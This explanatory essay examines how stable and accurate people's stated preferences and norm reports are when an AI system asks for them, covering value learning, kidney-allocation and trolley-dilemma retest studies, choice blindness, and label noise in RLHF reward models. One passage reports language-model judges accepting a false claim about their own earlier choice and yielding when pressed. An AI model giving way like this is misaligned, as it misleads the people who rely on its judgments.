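# How reliable are people's reports of their norms and preferences when an AI system asks repeatedly?

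## Why would an AI system ask people about their norms and preferences, and what is a reliable answer?

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system infer what people value from their answers, choices or other behaviour, and then act on what it has inferred. It is needed because a program does what its designers specified, which may differ from what they meant. Nate Soares described this problem early on in a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies advanced AI. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), a superintelligent machine "will act as programmed", whatever its makers intended. Soares discussed how to build a system that learns what to value, for instance from labelled examples.

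*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes a plan that, in its simplest form, is to ask people a large number of questions about what they want, train a model of their values on the answers, and optimise the AI system to do well by that model. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, which has the same title, presents this as how the company hoped to align its own systems. If people answered every question about their values reliably and accurately, the only uncertainty left would be in the machine learning. But people have limited knowledge and a variety of biases, so the quality of their answers is a research problem in its own right. That quality may depend on the form of elicitation, meaning the procedure that gets people to state a preference or a norm.

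### What watching people leaves open

Four tenants, Ruth, Joel, Marta and Sam, share a flat and an assistant that controls the speakers, the front-door lock and a camera in the hall. Over several months the assistant has to find out how late music may play, whether guests may stay the night, and who may see the camera's pictures. It could start by watching what the tenants do. Ruth turns the music down at ten every evening. She may like quiet, she may like loud music but turn it down for Joel, who gets up at five, or she may mean to turn it down at nine and lose track of time. All three explanations fit the assistant's log, but they call for different settings on a night when Joel is away.

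Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this ambiguity into a theorem. Their target was inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a person's goals from the person's actions, usually on the assumption that people act optimally apart from random slips. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into a policy π, the person's actual pattern of behaviour. The observer knows π and looks for a pair that satisfies

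*p*(*R*) = π.

For any reward function, some planner makes this equation true, namely the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Longer observation does not help, because the theorem holds even if the observer knows π perfectly.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest. Ruth might want nothing and turn the music down regardless. She might want each thing she does, or detest each thing she does and pick the worst option every time. Any sensible account of Ruth also has a counterpart of about the same complexity, in which all her values are reversed and her planning is reversed to match. This part of the argument is less secure than the theorem, because it depends on measuring simplicity in a "reasonable" programming language, and nobody has settled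 what counts as one. Still, a learner needs some assumption about how people's values connect with their behaviour, and observation alone cannot supply it.

If asked, Ruth can explain that she turns the music down for Joel. But her answer is behaviour too, so the theorem covers it just as it covers her turning the volume knob. Learning her preferences from the answer requires assuming that people mostly know what they want and mostly say so. Everyone relies on this assumption among friends, and experiments can probe it, for example by putting the same question to the same person twice.

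*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) argues against relying on questionnaires or actions alone, because questionnaires often bring incomplete and hypothetical answers that do not reflect what people do in real life, and actions leave the values behind them implicit. The paper proposes combining people's actions with the reasons they give for them, and asking about a particular act. "Why did you turn the music down last night?" would be a better question for Ruth than "How much do you value quiet?"

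The assistant cannot rely on general custom either. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for home robots, gives the robot household rules that hold all week. Some of its test episodes come in two versions with opposite rules: elders get their food before children in one house and after them in the other. A robot that guesses from custom will be right in only one of the two houses. The benchmark provides the rules, but in the flat somebody has to state them, probably more than once, because circumstances and people change. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 172 papers, defines value alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents that has to manage the cognitive limits of both.

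### What I want, and what people here are supposed to do

Household assistants need several kinds of facts about their users. *EgoAsk* (2026) lists, among others, who owns which objects, the social norms for handling other people's belongings, and where each person likes things kept. Some of these are preferences and some are norms, and a question about one can easily become a question about the other.

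If the assistant asks Sam whether he would like music after eleven, his answer is a preference report, a statement of which option he would choose or how he would rank or rate the options. If it asks whether loud music is allowed in the flat after eleven, his answer is a norm report. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) defines norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for its various members in different situations. Norms can be minor and unwritten, such as how loudly to talk in a conversation. Sam may want loud music until one in the morning and correctly report that it isn't allowed in the flat. The assistant would wake Joel if it recorded Sam's wish as the rule, and if it recorded the rule as his wish, it would keep the music off even on a weekend when Sam has the flat to himself.

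Privacy norms depend heavily on the situation. *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity* (2018) uses a theory in which a flow of information respects privacy when it conforms to the norms of its context, and changing any one feature of the flow may break a norm. For example, nobody may mind if a hall camera shows the tenants who is at the door, but sending the same picture to the landlord's phone may break a norm. An AI system that asks "Is the camera all right?" is therefore hardly asking about a norm unless it specifies who sees what.

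Even a well-specified question about a norm can elicit different kinds of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes a person's own view of what people ought to do (a personal normative belief) from their beliefs about what others do (empirical expectations) and about what others think people ought to do (normative expectations). The wording of a question can affect which of these people report. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives the example of a trust game, in which an investor hands money to a trustee who decides how much to give back. Asking "How much should the trustee return?" may reveal the community's standard when asking "How much do most trustees return?" would not.

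Suppose each of the four tenants thinks it is fine for a guest to stay on a weeknight but believes the other three would object. Social scientists call this pluralistic ignorance. If the assistant asks for their own views, all four will say that guests are welcome, and if it asks what the others would approve of, all four will say that the others would object. All eight answers will be sincere. *Measuring Social Norms in Economics* (Görges and Nosenzo, 2020) adopts an account in which social norms rest on beliefs about what other people approve and disapprove of, and a person's own view is not necessarily relevant. On that account, the flat has a norm against weeknight guests, and an assistant that asked only for the tenants' own views could understand each of them correctly and still be wrong to report that no such norm exists.

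Watching would not show whether there is a rule against weeknight guests. No guest has ever stayed on a weeknight, but that could also be because nobody happened to invite one. Görges and Nosenzo make the same point about women's employment. Women may do less paid work than men because a norm demands it, because employers pay them less, or because they value time at home differently, and we cannot tell which from employment figures alone.

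### A perfectly repeatable answer can be wrong

A person's answers are reliable if they stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. Test-retest reliability is how closely the same people's answers agree when they are asked the same question again later. For a single question, a useful measure is response stability, the share of a person's answers that match their most frequent one. If the assistant asks Sam ten times whether guests may stay on a weeknight and he says yes eight times, his stability is 80% and his instability is 20%. Stability on a yes-or-no question cannot fall below 50%, and someone who answered ten times by tossing a coin would average about 62%, so a value in the low sixties is not evidence of a settled opinion.

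Accuracy is how well an answer matches the thing it is about. For example, the tenants might have agreed when they moved in to stop loud music at eleven, and have kept to it since. If the assistant asks Joel and Marta on the first of each month when loud music has to stop, Joel, who is remembering the rule of his previous flat, might answer ten o'clock five months running. Marta might answer half past ten, half past eleven, eleven, a quarter to eleven and a quarter past eleven. Joel's answers are perfectly reliable but an hour too early, while Marta's change every month and average exactly eleven. Asking more often helps with Marta because her errors fall on both sides of eleven and cancel out, but it only makes the assistant more confident in Joel's wrong answer.

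Preference reports can fail in the same way. Ruth may tell the assistant every month that she wants an alert whenever someone comes to the door, but switch the alerts off within minutes each time they start.

To measure reliability, a researcher needs only the same person and the same question a second time. Accuracy requires something outside the answer to compare it with, and what that is depends on the question:

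| Question to a tenant | What the answer reports | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Would you like music after eleven? | Preference | The tenant's real choices, or the tenant's answer after long reflection |
| Do you think loud music should stop at eleven? | Own view of the norm | Little beyond the tenant: what he or she says in private, or does when it costs something |
| Do the others stop at eleven? | Belief about behaviour | A log of when the music stops |
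| Do the others think it should stop at eleven? | Belief about approval | The others' own views |
| Is loud music allowed here after eleven? | Norm report | What all the tenants expect and approve of, taken together |

The beliefs about other people are the easiest to check. *Measuring norms* (Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough, 2024) describes a two-step method for doing this, due to Bicchieri and Xiao. Participants first state their own view of the most appropriate action. They then predict how the others' stated views will be distributed, and are paid for accuracy. No payment rewards honesty in the first step, so people may give the answer that makes them look good. If they do, a participant can predict the others' statements perfectly and still be wrong about what the others think.

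Preferences are harder to check, because comparing Ruth's report with her choices assumes that her choices reveal what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this inference needs an extra assumption. Perhaps she does want the alerts but cannot stand the chime. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* offers a more demanding standard, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium: the answer a person would give with their biases pointed out, all the world's knowledge available and unlimited time to think. This may be the right standard for accuracy, but no experimenter can observe that answer, and the paper leaves open how well the idea applies to actual people.

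If Sam answers yes in March and no in April but his preference has not changed, one of the answers is inaccurate. Inconsistency is therefore evidence of error even when nobody knows the right answer, unless Sam changed his mind or had no preference to begin with and formed one on the spot each time.

### Where the answers come from

Most of the evidence on such answers comes from three kinds of work, the first of which is about moral choices. Researchers who want an AI system to decide who gets a scarce medical resource, or whom a self-driving car should protect, show people pairs of options and ask them to pick one. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports surveys in which two fictional patients need the only available kidney. The patients may differ in the years of life they stand to gain, the number of people who depend on them, or how much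 they drank before the diagnosis. Researchers use a statistical model to infer how much weight a respondent gives each feature from many such choices, rather than from stated principles. Developers can then use the model to constrain an AI system's goals.

Training language models uses far more answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start with a model that can already respond to requests and have it produce two or more responses to the same prompt. An annotator, a person who judges outputs to make training data, marks which response is better. The developers use many such comparisons to fit a reward model, a second model that predicts which response people would prefer. The formula they use treats each choice as a noisy sign of a difference in quality. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, and may repeat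 the process with new comparisons of the improved model's responses.

Developers mostly collect comparisons because, as Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Some developers also collect ratings of single responses, on a scale from one to five or with a thumb up or down. Annotators can often show how strongly they prefer a response, on five- or eight-point scales, but developers commonly reduce this to better or worse before training. The preferred response is only better than the alternative shown. Both may be wrong, and the annotator still has to choose one unless the form allows a tie.

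In the remaining kind of work, a system questions the person it serves, as the assistant in the flat does. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents one such system, CLIPR. A language model searches sample requests for features on which the user's wishes are still unknown, asks about them, and condenses the conversation into a short list of standing rules. In one conversation, a user wanted drinks cold, "always", and no caffeine after 2 p.m. CLIPR recorded that it should always serve drinks cold and avoid caffeinated ones after lunch. The change from 2 p.m. to "after lunch" shows that errors can enter after the person has answered.

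All this work depends on the assumption that one answer reflects a lasting preference. Boerstler and colleagues observe that researchers surveying moral preferences in AI almost always ask each participant each question only once, which is reasonable only if people would answer the same way later. Wu (2026) writes in *Aligning to Illusions* that RLHF developers take annotators' choices to reflect stable internal states that do not depend on who asks the question or how. On that view, one annotation per pair is enough. Hyk and Saisubramanian explicitly assume that preferences stay stable for as long as the system is in use, and that later corrections are meant to fix mistakes in elicitation.

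The harm from a bad answer differs a good deal between these cases. An annotator's slip affects one comparison among a great many, and random slips partly cancel out, whereas a tenant's single answer can become a rule that applies every evening. CLIPR asks its user again when its decisions start to fail, and it accepts a new rule only if that rule does at least as well on the decisions the user has already judged. This is a sensible guard against one careless reply, but if Ruth's taste has changed since the winter, the decisions she judged in January count against the rule she wants in May.

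## How often do people change their answer to the same question?

Boerstler and colleagues tested whether one answer is enough by asking people the same moral questions repeatedly over two weeks. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online pool of survey-takers, and invited them to ten sessions, one every weekday. In each session, a participant judged 60 pairs of fictional kidney patients. Most pairs combined features at random, but six appeared in every session. The researchers varied the patients' positions on the screen and the order of their features so that participants would be less likely to recognise a pair and repeat an earlier answer from memory.

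The researchers ran the experiment twice. In Study One, they described the patients by four features and showed each of the six pairs once per session. In Study Two, they used five features and showed each pair twice per session, so a participant who came to every session judged it twenty times. Three of the pairs had an obvious answer. In one, the first patient would gain 20 years of life, had two elderly dependents and had waited five years for a kidney, while the second would gain five years, had no dependents and had waited three years. The second patient's only advantage was being able to work ten more hours a week. In the other three pairs, the advantages were more evenly split. For example, one patient would gain 25 years rather than 20 and had two dependents rather than one, but the other had waited seven years rather than five and could work 30 hours a week rather than 10.

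On the obvious pairs in Study Two, participants gave their most frequent answer at least 99% of the time. On the divisive pairs, they did so 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9% of the time on average. The figures for Study One's divisive pairs were higher, between 89.7% and 95.3%, but on two of those three pairs over 90% of the answers favoured the same patient, so they did not divide people much. Misclicks probably explain little of the instability, because participants in Study Two had to confirm each choice in a pop-up window, and on the repeated pairs they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials.

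People varied widely around these averages. On each divisive pair in Study Two, between 15 and 23 participants gave the same answer every time, while eight or nine had a stability below 70%. (These counts are approximate, because they add up to 55 people and the analysis covers 52.) Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

### What a stability of 86% means

Someone with a stability of 86% gives their less usual answer 14% of the time, and that is the risk a researcher takes by asking once. The chance that two of this person's answers will disagree is higher, because the unusual answer can come first or second:

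2 × 0.86 × 0.14 ≈ 0.24

| Response stability | Chance that a single answer is the unusual one | Chance that two answers disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 2% |
| 94% | 6% | 11% |
| 86% | 14% | 24% |
| 80% | 20% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

The calculation applies to one person and treats their answers as independent. In a group whose stability averages 86% but varies from person to person, the chance of disagreement is lower. Suppose half the group never changes its answer and the other half has a stability of 72%. Two answers from the same person will never disagree in the first half and will disagree about 40% of the time in the second, or about 20% overall. With the spread of stabilities that Boerstler and colleagues report, two answers from the same participant to a divisive pair would disagree about one time in five.

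The average score from pure guessing falls as the question is asked more times. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would average 75% over two answers, 66% over six, 62% over ten and 59% over twenty. The 86% in Study Two is therefore about two-thirds of the way from guessing to perfect consistency. The eight or nine participants who scored below 70% may have had no view on that pair, since someone tossing a coin twenty times would score below 70% nearly nine times out of ten.

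Response stability also doesn't depend on the order of the answers. Sam's eight yeses and two noes about weeknight guests give 80% in any order, but the assistant would have more reason to change the rule if his two latest answers were the noes than if the noes had come months apart.

### Harder choices and more people

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) used a similar design with many more participants. They described each patient by eight features, ran up to five sessions, and repeated six pairs twice in each session. They made the pairs harder by adding trade-offs, from seven features against one in the two easiest pairs to four against four in the two hardest. One pair of intermediate difficulty compared an obese patient who had no dependents, did not drink and had no criminal record with a patient of normal weight who had three dependents, one drink a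 day and a record of two serious crimes.

In the analysis by Keswani and colleagues, 404 people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They were most consistent where seven features favoured the same option. Keswani and colleagues define response stability in words as the share of answers that deviate from a person's most frequent one, but their formula calculates the share that match it. They must have meant the formula, because deviations can never make up more than half of the answers.

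Both teams checked whether people waver when the choice is close for them. They estimated a weight β for each feature *F* from a person's choices, using the Bradley-Terry model:

ln [P(choose A) / P(choose B)] = Σ β*F* (A*F* − B*F*)

The right-hand side is the difference between two scores, one for each patient. If the scores are equal, the person is as likely to choose A as B, and the further apart they are, the more predictable the choice. On the divisive pairs in Study Two, people whose scores for the two patients were further apart gave more stable answers (a correlation of 0.43). But Boerstler and colleagues estimated the weights from all of a person's answers, including those to the repeated pairs, so changing their answer to a pair could have made its two scores closer. Keswani and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating the weights only from pairs that did not repeat, and they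 still found less stability on close choices.

The number of differences between the patients seems to matter less. One of the obvious pairs in Study Two differed on all five features, as the divisive pairs did, and participants' answers to it were still 99% stable. Stable answers to easy pairs add little to a model of a person's values. Close calls are more informative because they show where the person's choice switches from one patient to the other, but the answers to them are less dependable.

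### Who stayed, and what was at stake

Many people dropped out of these studies. Boerstler and colleagues recruited 30 people for Study One and 82 for Study Two, but only 19 and 52 of them answered at least half of the questions. Of the 1,410 participants in the larger study, 404 completed three or more valid sessions and 132 completed all five. People who keep coming back and pass the attention checks are probably more careful than those who leave, so a broader population might well be less stable. Both teams also discarded answers that took unusually long, which may make people look more stable than they are, because participants in Study Two spent longer on their unusual answers than on their usual ones (an average of 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair).

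It's harder to say how real decisions would compare. The participants were laypeople, the patients were fictional, and the answers didn't affect who got a kidney. A transplant doctor may already have settled rules for choices that a survey-taker has to work out on the spot. Real stakes might make people think harder, but they also bring pressure from relatives and colleagues, which can vary from day to day. Boerstler and colleagues acknowledge that doctors or kidney patients might change their answers more or less often, and for different reasons.

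The time span was also short. Sessions in the larger study were about two days apart, and people who completed all five took a little over eight days. Few of them probably had an experience in that time that made them rethink who deserves a kidney. The results are therefore evidence of how much people's answers differ when little has happened in between, and much weaker evidence of how much a household's answers would change over a year.

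### A week between two verdicts on the trolley problem

People's views on kidney allocation might be unusually unsettled, so it helps to look at other moral questions too. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people, nearly all British, six dilemmas in which an agent can save five people by causing the death of one. The best-known dilemma of this type involves diverting a runaway trolley. Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from "Definitely should do it" to "Definitely should not do it", then did so again six to eight days later. The researchers changed the characters' names for the second round to make the dilemmas less recognisable.

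On average, 14% of participants crossed the midpoint of the scale from one week to the next. The share ranged from 8% to 20% across the dilemmas. These reversals averaged 3.6 points, which is more than a small adjustment around a neutral view. Another 11% of participants moved onto or off the midpoint.

The 14% is the share of people whose two answers disagreed, so the comparable figure from the kidney studies is one in five. The instability figure in those studies looks identical to the 14% but measures something else. The kidney participants also had no neutral option. If a forced choice had made half of the people who moved onto or off the midpoint reverse their verdict, the rate for the dilemmas would have been just under 20%. With that rough adjustment, people's answers disagreed about equally often on the two subjects.

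The instability was again spread across many people. Just over half of the participants reversed their verdict on at least one of the six dilemmas, but only about one in twenty did so on three or more. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 participants back for a third session. Those who had changed a rating between the first two sessions were more likely to change it again, which would be unexpected if they had been persuaded of a new view. About 16% of participants said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind, and they accounted for only 19% of the reversals. People are not always good at reporting why they changed an answer, so this last figure deserves less weight than the ratings.

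### Values and attitudes to risk

Psychologists usually express test-retest reliability as a correlation. A correlation of 1 means people keep the same position relative to one another, and 0 means their earlier answers don't help predict their later ones. The average correlation for the trolley-style dilemmas was 0.66 between the first two sessions and 0.74 between the second and third.

A correlation cannot be converted directly into a rate of changed answers. Of six dilemmas, Transplant had the fewest participants reverse their verdict (8%), but its correlation was only 0.61. Baby had the highest correlation, 0.74, although 12% reversed their verdict. This is probably because people largely agreed about Transplant. When almost everyone gives a similar answer, a few changes are enough to substantially change how participants rank relative to one another. The obvious kidney pairs would be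 an extreme case, with 99% stability and hardly any differences between people for a correlation to measure.

People's answers to general moral statements are not clearly steadier than their answers to dilemmas. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire asks how far people agree with short statements about matters such as fairness, loyalty and authority. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite two sets of retest correlations for it, one from 0.68 to 0.82 and the other from 0.46 to 0.75. Rehren's earlier *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020) directly compared dilemmas with this questionnaire and another one, and found that all three were about equally stable on three measures. The strangeness of trolley problems therefore probably doesn't explain why people's answers to them change.

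Researchers have followed broad personal values, such as benevolence or conformity, for much longer. *A Systematic Literature Review of Longitudinal Studies Assessing Schwartz's Value Orientations* covers 25 adult samples and reports that people's positions relative to one another were moderately to highly stable, even through potentially life-changing events. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* includes a German panel whose members were 21 on average in 1990. Correlations between successive waves ranged from 0.43 to 0.72 for openness to change, conservation and self-enhancement, and were higher by the time participants had reached their forties than at the start. Adolescents' values were less stable, with correlations over three years ranging from 0.30 to 0.56 in *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*.

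The adult correlations over several years are not much lower than those for moral questionnaires over far shorter periods. If people's values were changing quickly, the longer gap should have lowered the correlations much more. The questionnaires differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that much of the disagreement between two answers is already there after a few days.

People's attitudes to risk are generally measured more reliably by asking them to describe themselves than by having them choose between gambles. Psychologists tend to use the first method, while economists often use the second, sometimes with real money. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled 358 measures of risk preference from panels with 579,114 respondents. They estimated reliability as the share of the differences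 between people that does not come from random error. It was 0.61 for self-described willingness to take risks and 0.25 for tasks such as choosing between lotteries. Some tasks give more stable results. In a much smaller study, *Valuation in major depression is intact and stable in a non-learning environment*, risk preferences estimated from choices at different visits had an average correlation of 0.57 for people without a psychiatric diagnosis and 0.54 for people with depression.

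Bagaïni and colleagues also found that people's self-descriptions were almost unrelated to their choices in tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.1 or less, and the poor reliability of the tasks explained little of this. Someone can describe themselves as cautious year after year, yet that answer may not help much to predict which gambles they will take. So the fact that self-descriptions are more stable is not enough reason for an AI system to ask for them instead of having people choose.

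### Does the rule behind the answers change?

A model fitted to many of a person's answers might be more stable than the individual answers. Boerstler and colleagues tested this by fitting a separate model to each session's 60 answers. They then counted how often two models of the same person, from different days, predicted the same choice across every possible pair of patients. With random forests, a method that combines many decision trees, the models agreed on 81% of pairs in Study One and 80% in Study Two. Models of two different people agreed on 75% and 73%, which at first glance is only slightly less often.

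That comparison is unfair to the participants. Boerstler and colleagues compared different people using models fitted to all of each person's sessions, up to 600 answers, but compared one person's sessions using models fitted to only 60 answers each. Models fitted to fewer answers are less precise, so two models of the same person will differ partly by chance, depending on which pairs that person happened to see.

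To estimate how much the models fitted to a person's answers would disagree even if that person's rule stayed fixed, Boerstler and colleagues simulated a chooser that always applied one order of priorities, and fitted models to its answers in the same way. These models agreed on 88% to 90% of pairs, depending on the study and the type of model. Between 56% and 64% of the disagreement among real people's models would therefore have arisen even with a fixed rule. The rest is not proof that people's rules change, because the simulated chooser made no slips. A real person with a fixed rule and an occasional slip would also produce models that differ from session to session. The researchers took the gap between real people and the simulated chooser as evidence that people change how they decide, but a fairer test would have given the simulated chooser a realistic rate of slips.

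The larger study measured model stability with a correction for the agreement that two models would reach by chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Keswani and colleagues fitted eight weights to 60 answers per session, or 7.5 answers per weight, and did not simulate a person who chooses consistently. If the models fitted to such a person's answers in different sessions agreed on 89% of pairs, as in the smaller studies, and chance agreement were 50%, the score would be (0.89 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.78 rather than 1. It would probably be lower still with eight weights to estimate instead of four or five. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a person's priorities have changed.

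Models built from a person's answers in two sessions agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a rank correlation of −0.12 between the gap and agreement). This suggests that some people's preferences changed, because a model based on sixty answers is as imprecise after eight days as after two, so imprecision alone should not cause a decline. But the effect is small, and people who returned sooner may have differed in other ways from those who returned later.

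Keswani and colleagues then divided the participants into four groups by whether they were above or below the median on each kind of stability.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted models | People | Pattern across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few features, and concentrated further on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with a more complex rule, then simplified it |
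| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features, with similar weights |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features, and changed their weights considerably |

The group sizes do not estimate how many people are unstable, because a median split labels about half of any population unstable, however steady its members are. The published formula for a person's overall model stability also adds up the scores from successive sessions, so people who came to fewer sessions would have been more likely to land in the unstable groups unless Keswani and colleagues adjusted for this.

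The groups differed in how well AI models could predict their answers. With a neural network trained separately on each person's answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both counts than for people who were stable on both. With GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was five points. Part of this gap is inevitable because the models were tested against unstable answers. If a person gives their usual answer 86% of the time, a model that always predicts that answer will still be wrong 14% of the time. For people who were unstable on both counts, errors also grew with the number of questions since training, and this increase was clear for three of the four sessions on which the researchers trained a model. The increase could reflect a shift in people's priorities or more careless answers as the study went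 on.

At the end of the fifth session, participants rated how much each feature had influenced them, ranked the features, and could describe their strategy in their own words. Keswani and colleagues compared these accounts with the importance of each feature in the fitted models. The people with the most stable answers gave ratings that were further from the fitted values than those of the unstable groups. They seem to have relied on a few features while rating several others as important too. The difference was borderline significant (*p* = 0.05) and did not appear in the rankings or written descriptions. The fitted values are also estimates, so when they differ from a person's own account, the model may be wrong.

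## Do people know what they prefer and what they have just chosen?

The kidney participants' accounts of what had influenced them did not always match their choices. People might also fail to notice when the record of a choice is wrong. Suppose Sam tells the assistant that guests may stay on weeknights, but a software fault stores the opposite. A moment later the assistant reads the entry back as his own answer and asks for his reasons. In experiments of this kind, people often accept the wrong answer and give reasons for it.

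### Swapping a choice for its opposite

Psychologists call this failure choice blindness. Johansson, Hall and colleagues first demonstrated it with a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). An experimenter showed each participant 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the more attractive face in each pair. In three rounds, a card with the other face lay hidden behind each photograph. The experimenter put the photographs face down and slid the hidden card across the table, covering the chosen photograph with his sleeve. About two seconds later, the participant picked up the card with the face they had rejected and had to explain why they had chosen it.

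Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Even with unlimited viewing time and dissimilar faces, they noticed no more than 27%. Including swaps they identified only afterwards, they detected at most 26% overall. Their explanations for swapped and unswapped choices were equally detailed, emotional and confident. Some people gave reasons that applied only to the substituted face. Others described the face they had chosen, for example by praising a smile while holding a picture of a solemn-looking woman. When the researchers described such a trick to people who had noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have spotted it.

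The effect also occurs with food and drink. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) asked people to choose between two jams or two teas. The researchers then secretly switched the contents of the containers and asked participants to sample their chosen one again and explain the choice. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams tasted as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

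Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a similar trick on moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate from 1 to 9 how much they agreed with 12 statements. About half rated general principles, and the others rated statements about issues then prominent in Swedish public debate. The original statements were on a slip lightly glued to the first page of the questionnaire. When a participant folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to stronger glue there and came off, uncovering reversed statements. The ratings stayed in place, so someone who had strongly agreed that the government should not monitor e-mail now appeared to agree strongly that it should. The experimenter then asked the participant to read out and explain three answers, two of which the trick had reversed.

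Participants corrected just under half of the reversals, and 69% of them left at least one uncorrected. The undetected reversals moved people's opinions by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. Three raters who did not know the original ratings judged the recorded explanations and agreed that 53% of participants had argued clearly for the opposite of their first answer at least once.

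### The same test on the comparisons behind RLHF

Wu applied this procedure to the text comparisons that RLHF depends on. Fifty people from Prolific each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of annotated conversations. After half of the choices, they had to write why the selected response was better, with only that response on the screen. In four of these cases, the screen showed the rejected response instead, labeled as the participant's choice.

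Two language models scored the resulting 200 explanations. They counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly wrote that they had not selected this response, not if they merely criticised it. By this standard, participants missed 182 of the 200 swaps (91%). Wu gives a confidence interval of 86% to 94%, but this treats the explanations as independent. Each person wrote four, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

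Wu also had language models sort the explanations by which response they described, and then checked the results by hand:

| Content of the explanation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Described the response the participant had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the substitute | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to match to either response | 71 | 35.5% |

These figures make the 91% less dramatic. More than a third of the explanations for undetected swaps gave reasons that fitted the original choice. The people who wrote them remembered something about the response they had preferred, and may have written from memory without reading the screen closely. People clearly adopted the substitute as their own choice in only a fifth of all the explanations.

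Developers can also have language models judge responses in place of people, so Wu tested 15 models from eight providers on 200 pairs of responses. After a model chose one, Wu told it in a neutral tone that it had chosen the other. The models accepted this 0% to 34% of the time. When Wu removed a model's earlier reasoning from the conversation, acceptance rose from near zero to over 50% in some cases. Nearly all the models gave in when explicitly pressed to reconsider. Wu concluded that they detect a swap by matching text and do not monitor their own choices. But the conversation is such a model's only record of its earlier reasoning, so removing that reasoning also removes the evidence it would need to object. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

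### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu's third experiment measured how much damage wrong labels would cause. Wu took the 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF, reversed a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them, and trained reward models of two sizes, 86 million and two billion parameters, on the result. Wu then measured the reward margin, which is how much higher a model scores the response annotators preferred than the one they rejected. The average margin halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one.

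Developers usually check a reward model's accuracy, meaning the share of test pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. The Bradley-Terry model explains why the margin suffers first. If annotators prefer response A with probability *p*, and a share *s* of the labels is reversed at random, A will appear as the preferred response with probability

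*q* = (1 − *s*)*p* + *s*(1 − *p*)

and the fitted margin will be ln[*q* / (1 − *q*)]. With *p* = 0.9 and no reversed labels, the margin is about 2.2. Reversing 20% of the labels lowers *q* to 0.74 and the margin to about 1.05. The margin has halved, but A still scores higher, so accuracy on this pair hasn't changed.

A small drop in accuracy can also result from many changes that partly cancel out. With 30% of the labels reversed, the reward model changed its ranking on about 20% of the test pairs. Accuracy fell by only 4.5 points, so the model must have gone from right to wrong on about 12% of pairs and from wrong to right on about 8%. The correlation between its scores and response length also rose from 0.16 to 0.29. Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of several candidate responses. With half of the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random, although the reward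 model's own scores kept rising.

Participants in Wu's human experiment missed 91% of the swaps, which suggests that annotators would miss many misclicks and storage errors even if a site showed them their choice and asked for a reason. The confirmation pop-up in the kidney study is therefore weaker evidence that participants seldom misclicked, although their stable answers to the obvious pairs still support that conclusion. The 91% does not measure how many labels are wrong in practice, because Wu swapped the responses after participants had chosen, and an ordinary annotation site would have stored their original choices correctly.

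### Does missing a swap mean having no preference?

Wu takes the three experiments together as evidence that the way developers ask for preferences shapes the signal they train on. The experiments don't establish whether someone who misses a swap had no preference. A direct test, which Wu leaves to future research, would be to present the same pair again and see whether the two answers agree more often than chance. In the kidney study, most people's answers were too stable to be random, even on divisive pairs.

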